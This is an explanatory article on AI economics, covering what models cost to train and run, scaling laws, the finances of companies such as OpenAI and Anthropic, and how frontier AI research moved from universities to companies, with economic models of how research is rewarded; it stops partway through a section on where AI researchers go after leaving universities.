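# Winner-takes-all competition in AI and the shift from university to company research

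## How modern AI models are built, paid for and sold

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as writing, recognising pictures and proving theorems. For most of its history, AI research took place mainly in universities. Since about 2015 companies have built most of the strongest systems, and only a few firms can still afford to build the best ones. Economists and governments now ask whether AI is a winner-takes-all market, where a small advantage over rivals brings all or nearly all of the reward. The answer depends a good deal on how models are made, what they cost to develop, and who pays.

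### Training and inference

Most AI products today run on foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can then adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term. Familiar examples include the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the main stage, pre-training, software feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then uses more selective data and human ratings to fit the model for a purpose such as conversation or programming. Inference is the running of the finished model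 to answer users. Training and inference compete for the same scarce computing power, which the industry calls compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, schedules its training around the hours when customers are busiest.

The final training run, which produces the released model, is the smaller part of what developers spend on compute for research and development (R&D). People often quote its cost as the price of the whole model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, machine-generated training data, and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax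 and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs came to roughly 23% and 12% of it. All three companies spent most of this money on working out what to train, though the sample is small and the error bars are wide.

### Scaling laws

Few investors would put up such sums if each new model were a lottery ticket. A statistical regularity made it less of one.

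Researchers score a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, data and compute grow. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The model's depth, width and other design details mattered little by comparison. The team worked at OpenAI, though the first author also listed Johns Hopkins University as an affiliation.

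In its basic form the law is

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A is a constant, and the exponent α fixes how quickly extra compute pays off. In language models α is often small. Suppose it is 0.05. Doubling the compute then closes about 3% of the gap between the loss and its floor, ten times the compute closes about 11%, and closing half of the gap takes roughly a million times as much. Improvement is dependable, in other words, and gets steeply more expensive.

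A developer also has to decide how to divide a given budget between model size and training data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes how work from 2022 framed this choice. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. A model that is too small cannot capture all the information in the data, and if it is too large for its data, many of its parameters add nothing. The best model size for a given budget is between these extremes.

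Scaling laws let a developer train a series of small models cheaply, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how a far larger model will perform before paying for it. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, consider these laws important because they reduce companies' uncertainty when deciding whether to invest. In the data they cite, the compute used for frontier models (the most capable at any given time) had grown about fourfold a year for fifteen years. Spending grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips were getting cheaper.

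The slope of a scaling law's curve differs from one experimental setting to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. Scaling laws have removed much of the guesswork from engineering, but they predict a model's loss, not its usefulness or revenue, so the commercial risk is unchanged. Korinek and Vipra note that whether spending keeps growing will depend on whether the economic benefits scale as well.

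### What a model costs to make and to run

Once a model is trained, its parameters are a file that the developer can copy to as many data centres as it likes. One customer's use of the model does not reduce what is available to others, so a single costly training effort can serve any number of people.

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for each application that needs fine-tuning, and a low variable cost for inference. A fixed cost does not depend on how many customers a firm serves. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, the average cost per customer is F/q + c, which falls as q rises. They quote an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which is $130 per customer for a million customers and $1.30 for a hundred million. The same model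 can also edit prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in computer code, so the same spending serves many markets. In an earlier version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they had already inferred that this cost structure favours large suppliers.

Unlike ordinary software, an AI model has a low but real cost for each use, because every answer occupies expensive chips for as long as it takes to produce. In the spring of 2026 the leading firms were rationing compute. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute and had set daily limits for some subscribers, while Anthropic metered use at peak hours on weekdays.

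The research group Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers for which it could find figures. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and those for the other two from stock-exchange documents.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
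| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

All three spent far more than they earned, and each spent more on R&D compute than on inference. Inference was still a significant cost. Anthropic spent 60 cents on it for every dollar of revenue, whereas a word processor costs almost nothing to run.

That ratio seems to have changed quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the compute used to serve customers cost under 19 cents per dollar of revenue. This figure and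 the 2025 one may not follow the same accounting, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The lower figure fits the textbook picture of high fixed costs and modest variable costs better than the 2025 numbers did.

Firms pay the fixed cost repeatedly, because models go out of date and a firm starts paying for the next one while the current one is still earning money. By Korinek and Vipra's count, OpenAI released seven updates in the twenty months after the first version of GPT-4. Several of them came shortly after a competitor had taken first place in a public ranking.

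### Who builds AI, and where their money comes from

Universities fund AI research with government and foundation grants, tuition, endowments and some company sponsorship. They publish most of their findings and train the researchers companies hire. They rarely sell models, so a popular result brings in no stream of revenue to buy more compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two best-known companies whose main business is AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for compute. At first, most of that money came from Microsoft. Former OpenAI employees who disliked its commercial turn founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose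 as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell monthly subscriptions to their chatbots and charge other businesses for access to their models, usually by the number of tokens processed. OpenAI focuses more on consumers. The investment firm InterCapital estimates that Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 enterprises each pay it more than $100,000 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October 2026, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026).

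Revenue from customers does not cover all of the companies' costs. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including some $19 billion on R&D, according to Financial Times figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Anthropic is closer to breaking even. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating loss at $693 million for the first half of 2026. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is mostly an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. But Anthropic has also signed infrastructure contracts that Tully totals at $630 billion, and about 70% of that value cannot be cancelled. Investors fill the gap between current income and such commitments, and they put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single round in May 2026.

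Much of this money goes on to the large technology firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud businesses, renting out the computers in their data centres over the internet, and also develop their own AI. They can pay for it with income from advertising, software, retail and cloud services, although by mid-2026 the biggest such firms' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI rents its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist CoreWeave, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Building that much capacity from scratch would cost roughly $70 billion.

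Cloud owners and model companies are tied together in several ways. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through their online marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and it has begun to equip data centres for itself.

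Chip makers are one step further back in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most AI has run on, and in early 2024 one bank estimated that it had 98% of the data-centre GPU market. It now has more competition. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as processors that Google and Amazon have designed for their own clouds. Chip suppliers are paid when a developer builds capacity, whether or not the developer's model succeeds.

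Some developers give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began doing this with its Llama models in 2023, and Korinek and Vipra offer two reasons. Meta makes its money from advertising, so free models cost it no sales. The first Llama was also clearly behind the frontier, so giving it away was the only way to make it matter. Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published many of the strongest open-weight models. They earn money from consumer apps, paid access to models they host, projects for businesses and governments, licences, and the cloud and advertising sales that AI brings in indirectly. This revenue is small so far, and Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

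Spending on frontier AI is concentrated in a few firms and rising fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Scaling laws explain why a firm can expect a better model when it spends more, but not why a few firms are raising their spending so quickly when the returns in quality diminish so steeply. They also do not explain how far the work that companies reward differs from the work that universities reward, or what the field gains or loses when company-rewarded work displaces the other kind. Whether the present concentration can last is also an open question. High fixed costs suggest a market with few suppliers, but free models and competitors with similar capabilities suggest that leading firms will find it hard to keep their position.

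## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Companies have done AI research for almost as long as the field has existed. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, wrote one that learned backgammon. But universities produced most of the leading models until about 2014, when companies overtook them. By the early 2020s universities rarely trained the largest models. They still write most of the papers.

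### The size of the shift

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift from universities to companies. Eastwood describes their work in *Study*, written for MIT's business school. Companies' share of the ten AI models with the most parameters rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, companies held the top score, alone or with university partners, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Publishing changed much less. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

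The trend in training compute is similar to the trend in parameters. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 well-known models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University labs trained about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers have been the main producers since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022.

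Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly AI Index that counts "notable" models of any size. According to the *2023 AI Index Report*, universities made more of these models than companies until 2014, and companies have made more since, with 32 in 2022 compared with three from universities. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) reports that companies made 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87, a university made one, company–university teams made five, and other bodies made two. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

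Companies' share of the ten largest models had reached 96% by 2021, while their share of all notable models was still well below that in 2023. Companies displaced universities first in building the largest models and then, by this count, in building nearly all the other notable ones. The strength of the second claim depends on what counts as "notable".

### What counts as a notable model

Almost all of these model counts come from one database, which Epoch AI's researchers compile by hand. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson took their list of the largest models from an early version of it. Besiroglu and colleagues also used it, as does Stanford HAI. Because these counts share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The benchmark and conference figures come from other sources.

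By November 2026 the database covered more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) gives the criteria for calling one of them notable. A model has to meet only one:

- it improved on the state of the art;
- other researchers cited it heavily;
- it had more than a million monthly users;
- it was historically significant;
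- it cost more than $1 million to train.

The criteria on users and cost favour companies. A company can qualify by spending a million dollars, whereas a university group with a clever small model has to break a record or collect citations. Citations take years, so a recent university model may join the list long after publication. The cost criterion also seems fairly new, since Epoch AI's published criteria in 2024 did not include it. The criteria on users and cost account for some of the companies' current 92% share.

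The rule for assigning a model to a sector has a similar effect. Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from universities and at least 30% from companies. A model built by two professors and eight company engineers therefore counts as a company model.

Curators also keep adding older models. The 2023 edition of the AI Index listed 35 models from companies and universities combined for 2022, while the 2026 edition lists 91 notable models from all sources for the same year. The 2026 edition also has two counts of notable US models for 2025, 50 in the full report and 59 in the web chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. Small changes from one year to the next are not worth interpreting, and even the jump from 60% to nearly 90% between 2023 and 2024 may be partly due to the curators' choices.

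The database undercounts the work of both companies and universities. It misses models that companies train but do not publish. It also covers only models, while much academic work produces a dataset, a test, a proof, or a study of how someone else's model behaves. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of the progress in image recognition, came from university researchers and would not be counted.

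None of this could reverse a lead of 87 to one. The count is good evidence that companies build nearly all the models people use and talk about, but much weaker evidence about who comes up with the ideas.

### Dating the shift

Several events between 2012 and 2022 have a claim to be the turning point.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet competition by a wide margin |
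| March 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch, the small firm of AlexNet's creators, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, a London AI company |
| October 2015 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats a professional player at the board game Go |
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a non-profit laboratory |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer, the network design behind most later language models |
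| October 2018 | Google publishes the language model BERT |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3, then the largest language model |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) argued that large corporations began training models on a much larger scale in late 2015. They estimated the compute used in the final training run of each of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. Until about 2010 the amount doubled roughly every 21 months, in line with the improvement of computer chips, and then about every six months. The large corporate models formed a separate group, beginning with AlphaGo, and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their day. Sevilla and colleagues presumed that bigger budgets made the jump possible.

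Some of the most expensive early projects in this group were game-playing systems rather than products. Rough outside estimates put the training cost of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at $35 million, and that of AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, at $12 million. By the same kind of estimate, GPT-3, which OpenAI later sold, cost only about $4.6 million. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity might have justified the spending on games. A few companies were willing to spend sums on a single experiment that few university groups could have raised.

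The compute data are weak evidence for a sharp break in 2015, however. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that matched their selection, leaving at most about 20 models. They write that they are "not confident in the distinction" between these and ordinary models. The large models' compute also grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, compared with every six for ordinary models. At those rates, ordinary models would close a hundredfold gap in seven or eight years. The slower growth might be noise, since there were so few large models.

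Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with about three times as many estimates. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* compares a steady exponential curve with curves that bend or jump at some date. For notable models overall, none of the alternatives fit the data reliably better than the steady curve. The frontier, defined as the ten models with the most training compute at any given time, showed a clear break around 2018, after which growth slowed to about fourfold a year. This figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, because those two alone distorted the trend. With them removed, the plausible dates for a jump run from September 2014 to June 2020, so late 2015 is only one possibility.

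Later researchers have kept the date anyway. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) starts its data on 1 October 2015, but it takes that date from earlier work, so it is not independent evidence for it.

The better argument for 2015 is based on who was building the models, and the counts by sector can also be used to check the other candidate dates. The most popular alternative is 2012, when AlexNet persuaded many researchers that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would beat older methods. But AlexNet came from a university, at a time when university labs still trained most of the compute-heavy models. It was also less of a break from earlier work than its reputation suggests. Sevilla and colleagues point out that networks of similar size had existed since the early 2000s, that researchers had proposed using GPUs for machine learning by 2005,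 and that speech-recognition groups had turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. They date the start of the deep learning era to 2010, though their growth rates barely change if they use 2012 instead.

AlexNet matters more for what companies did next. Google bought its creators' firm within six months and DeepMind ten months after that. The timing fits the AI Index, in which companies passed universities in the number of significant models around 2014. The purchases also make sense as an early stage of the shift, because a company has to hire researchers before it can publish their models. Still, two purchases by one buyer can hardly have caused the whole shift, though they are a sign of it.

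OpenAI's creation of a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 is a better marker of the shift to company research than its founding. It did not publish its first GPT model until 2018, and by 2019 even a non-profit with famous backers had decided that it needed investors.

The Transformer came out in 2017, the year company-only teams became the main producers of compute-heavy models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable language models then grew more than ninefold a year between mid-2017 and May 2024. Language models started from a low base and caught up with the overall frontier around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Google published the Transformer design, so anyone could use it, but universities could not afford the very large training runs it suited.

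Epoch AI suggests an explanation for the 2018 slowdown that would also explain why universities left. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so a lab could grow its models quickly on a modest cluster of GPUs. Beyond roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, further growth required large dedicated clusters and better chips. Training GPT-3 took about thirty times as many operations. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the sector figures.

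The year 2015 is therefore a reasonable date for when companies took the lead in notable models, give or take a year or two. Universities almost disappeared from the development of the largest models later, mostly between 2017 and the early 2020s, before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues credit 16 to companies alone and one to universities alone.

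### The compute divide

Besiroglu and colleagues use the term "compute divide" for the gap in computing resources between company and university labs. To measure it, they recorded the hardware that researchers reported in 2,333 papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. On average, groups with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups did. Many company teams worked with equipment that a university could match, but around 30% had better equipment than the best-equipped university team, and most of the very large projects came from companies.

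The gap between the largest models was far wider than fivefold. ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences, was the largest model of its general type from a university-led team. Its developers had access to the supercomputers of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but they still used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest company model.

Money is the most obvious cause. In 2021 US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI research, and Eastwood notes that Google had spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019. Even a grant large enough to rent the chips would not have solved the whole problem, because training across many chips means splitting a model into parts and synchronizing them, and engineers often have to deal with hardware failures during a run. Companies employ specialists for this work, while a doctoral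 student in machine learning usually works alone or in a small group. Many leading company labs also belong to or partner with a cloud provider, so they get data-centre capacity cheaply or free.

The divide is partly by choice. University researchers work on a wider range of topics, many of which need little compute, and they may be less interested than companies in small improvements to well-studied methods. This makes the evidence on research topics hard to interpret. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams tended to fall. A 10% increase in such words was associated with a drop of about 1.7% in that share, and of about 2.8% in language modelling. High costs may have pushed academics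 out of these subfields, or companies may have moved many researchers into the subfields with the best commercial prospects, which also needed the most compute. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

The size of the divide varies by country. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues link this to government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which offer researchers unusually generous funding and compute.

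Many academics have adapted by studying models that companies have already trained. Google let anyone download BERT, and researchers soon used it as a standard baseline and studied the model itself. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT and its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3% of the conference's papers. This is a cheap way to do serious work on large models, but the companies that release the models partly decide which ones academics can study. Studying the most advanced models has also become harder. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and Stanford HAI reports that several of the most compute-heavy ones also came without parameter counts or dataset sizes.

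In other fields, universities and companies divide research easily. Eastwood compares AI with drug development, where they do roughly equal amounts. Universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost, and companies then pay for the clinical trials. Thompson argues that AI research is harder to divide because anyone who wants to add a basic capability to a system like ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. His argument holds for work on the largest models but applies less to new algorithms, theory and evaluation methods, which researchers can often develop on small models first.

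### What universities still lead in

Universities publish far more AI papers than companies do. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI publications with known author affiliations in 2024, government institutions 12% and companies 11.5%. In the United States, the companies' share was nearly 25%.

Publication volume is a poor measure of quality, but universities also lead in influential papers. From 2021 to 2024, they produced more of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, as listed by Stanford HAI, than any other sector. Companies working alone produced 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024, though recent lists can still change as citations build up. But companies' share of notable models grew over the same period, so they were probably still doing important research and publishing less of it.

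Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied preprints, the papers that researchers post online before formal review. They collected the preprints in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to sort them by the authors' employers. The yearly total rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Of the 2025 papers, they classified 18,335 as purely academic, 2,594 as purely from companies and 7,441 as mixed. They could not classify the other 16,462.

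Because a large share of the papers was unclassified, the researchers checked 50 of these from each year by hand and divided up the rest in the same proportions. After this adjustment, purely academic papers made up 64% of the total in both 2021 and 2025, company papers about 9% in both years, and mixed papers 27% and 28%. The samples are small, and the researchers counted government and military addresses as academic. Even so, universities' share of preprints held steady during the years when they almost disappeared from the list of notable models.

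Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academics and company researchers write papers together as often as chance would suggest. If a is the academic share of all authors and b is the company share, a randomly assembled team of k people includes both kinds with probability

P(k) = 1 − a^k − b^k

If four in five authors are academics, a team of five chosen without regard to sector would be mixed about 67% of the time. The researchers averaged this probability over the actual team sizes in each month and divided the real share of mixed papers by the result. A score of 1 would mean that people choose co-authors without regard to sector. Monthly scores mostly fell between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unclassified papers.

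A score below 1 is expected in any field, because people mostly write papers with colleagues from their own institution. The lack of a sustained rise in the score is more informative, because teams grew from an average of 4.4 authors to 5.5, which should have produced more mixed papers by chance alone. Maganur and Kejriwal suspect the compute divide is the cause, but they did not test this. Of the three subfields they examined separately, machine learning and computational linguistics showed no trend. Collaboration did increase in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, but from the lowest level of the three.

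## What universities and companies reward in research

Universities and companies recruit from the same pool of AI researchers but reward them for different results. A university mostly rewards researchers for being first to publish a finding. A company needs findings that bring in revenue, and it can often earn more from them if competitors never learn the details. Economists worked out many of the consequences of this difference decades before the current AI boom, and researchers can now partly test those predictions against pay records, patents and model releases.

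### Credit for publishing first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton described science as an institution with its own reward system, based mainly on recognition from other scientists. *The reward system of science* lists the four norms in Merton's account: universalism, communism, disinterestedness and organized scepticism. Merton used "communism" to mean that findings belong to the whole scientific community. Discoverers keep only the credit, so proving they were first matters a great deal after a breakthrough, as Garfield explains in *Ownership Rights in Science*.

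Someone who discovers something useful has a reason to keep it secret. The priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever publishes first, reverses that incentive, because scientists can claim a discovery only by making it public. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argue that this urgency to disclose distinguishes science from technology more than how abstract the knowledge is or who pays for it. Technologists, in their account, want the private income that a discovery can bring. By this definition, a company laboratory that publishes its results is doing science, while a professor who patents a result and withholds the details is engaged in technology.

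*Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) describes academic practices that reward quick and wide disclosure, including peer review and credit for papers that other researchers cite. The system wastes some effort, because two teams may do nearly identical work and the one that finishes second may get almost nothing for it. Recognition also depends on what other scientists value, which may not be what anyone would pay for.

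### How much of a discovery a company can keep

A company's reward from research depends on appropriability, the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that this share is usually so small that a market economy will spend too little on research. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to the people who use it. A company that can collect only a tenth of that value would lose $5 million, so it won't fund the research.

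Information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. They can also copy it cheaply, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents help, but Arrow thought no patent system could cover every use of an idea. In his example, a researcher finds that a certain metal resists high heat. Under such a system, every manufacturer that relies on this property would owe the discoverer payment, as would another researcher who later tested related metals and anyone who profited from those tests.

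Research is also risky, and full insurance against a failed project would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. Even when a company can charge for a discovery, the price keeps some people from using knowledge that would cost almost nothing to share.

Basic research suffers most because it is used mainly as an input to other research. Its value is hard to predict, and the company that funds it profits only by keeping others from using it. Arrow concluded that governments and other bodies outside the profit system should pay for such work, as they largely did already. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, with a qualification that matters for AI. A large firm with many products can use more of a basic discovery than a small specialist can, because such discoveries often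 prove useful in several fields.

The big AI developers fit Nelson's description. Google, for example, can use a better language model in its search engine, office software and cloud services. Selling access over the internet also eases Arrow's problem, because customers receive a model's answers but not its parameters. Competitors can still learn something from those answers, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. But a company can probably keep more of the value of a new training method than companies in Arrow's day could keep of most basic discoveries. If so, that helps explain why companies now pay for research that Arrow would have expected universities to do.

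Appropriability does not fully explain why universities should do research. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, point out that it justifies a subsidy for basic research, but a government could pay that subsidy to companies. They also cite a survey that found companies did more than 22% of US basic research between 1993 and 1997. Their explanation is based on who decides what a scientist works on.

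### When a line of research should pass to firms

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a line of research has several stages, and all of them must succeed to yield a product worth V. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative approach that interests the scientist but does not advance the product. The scientist's preference becomes known only when work on the stage begins, and the probability that it is for the practical approach is α. The amount of money that would compensate the scientist for having to follow the less attractive approach is z.

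A university promises its scientists freedom, so it can hire them for R, the least they would accept for work they choose themselves. A firm always directs them to the practical approach. Its scientists know this in advance and ask for R + (1 − α)z. If X is the value of reaching the next stage, the expected gain from one scientist's work is

university: αpX − R

firm: pX − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1 − α)(pX − z), so the firm is the better place for the work when pX is greater than z. Early on, X is small because many later stages could still fail, and it is better to use cheaper scientists who are free to choose what they work on. Near the end, X is large and it is worth paying to keep everyone on the task.

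Suppose a product worth $25 million takes two stages of research, and let α be one half, p one in ten, R $100,000 and z $300,000. The university then pays its scientist $100,000, and the firm pays $250,000. The calculation starts with the second stage. The firm can expect 10% of $25 million minus the $250,000 salary, or $2.25 million. The university can expect only 5% of $25 million minus the $100,000 salary, or $1.15 million, because its scientist works on something else half the time. The firm should therefore do the second stage.

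Success in the first stage is thus worth $2.25 million. A firm doing this stage would expect a tenth of that, $225,000, and pay $250,000 in salary, for a loss of $25,000. The university would expect $112,500 and pay $100,000, for a gain of $12,500. The research should therefore begin at the university, since no firm would begin it, and pass to the firm after the first success. This conclusion would change if the product were valuable enough.

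| Value of finished product | Expected gain, first stage at a university | Expected gain, first stage at a firm | Better place to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $12,500 | −$25,000 | University |
| $30 million | $37,500 | $25,000 | University |
| $50 million | $137,500 | $225,000 | Firm |

At $30 million, the firm would take over the idea immediately because it expects a profit, even though the first stage is worth more when done at the university. Aghion and colleagues call this early privatization. The loss is small in this example, but it can be much larger when the number of scientists varies. In their own eight-stage example, the best policy keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the whole line of research a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after one stage, the chance falls to 4.4% because the firm hires only about two scientists for the second stage.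 This example favors universities, however, because it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing.

The model implies that some of the shift of AI research to companies made economic sense. When deep learning began to work, the likely payoff from AI research rose, so firms should have taken over the research at an earlier stage than before.

The model counts only wages, and including compute strengthens the firm's position further. In the original version, universities can support early work that no firm would start only if αz > R. If each attempt also needs compute costing K, wherever it takes place, the condition becomes αz > R + K. In the example, αz is $150,000, so adding $100,000 of compute is enough to violate the condition. Neither the university nor the firm would then start work on a $25 million product. Lower salaries give universities an advantage when salaries are the main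 cost of research, but they matter little when one experiment costs more than a scientist's annual pay.

Aghion and colleagues also consider what happens if the alternative approach sometimes opens a new field. Firms in the model ignore this possibility because any new field would be too far from a product to be worth exploring at company wages. The research should then stay in a university until pX exceeds z plus the expected value of the new fields. This version of the model predicts that an idea will lead to a narrower range of later work if a firm owns it.

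They cite as evidence a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core line of business between its first business plan and its third year on the stock market. They call this evidence suggestive rather than a sharp test. Companies that reach the stock market are the ones whose first plan was most likely to have worked.

Firms do give some scientists freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M let certain employees spend one day a week on research of their own choosing. In an extension of the model, a manager must make an effort to learn which approach is practical, and has little reason to do so when the payoff is distant. As the product gets closer, supervision becomes worthwhile and the scientists' freedom shrinks. Scientists therefore cannot rely on a firm to leave them alone, and the model's case for universities depends on universities being able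 to promise that they will.

### What happened to researchers who left

Testing these ideas on AI requires knowing what researchers earn and what they do after they leave a university. Publication records alone are a poor guide because people who move to companies often stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) therefore links academic publication records to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau, which come from state unemployment insurance and cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs.

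The researchers first looked for people with an author's name who lived within 50 miles of the author's institution. They then searched those people's employment records for someone who had worked at that institution within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63% of paper-author pairs. Anyone who had published more papers in AI or a closely related field than in any other counted as an AI researcher. The final sample covers 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021.

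The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer other than universities, colleges and certain training schools, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies. People enter the data only after their first paper, so the data leave out company engineers who have never published.

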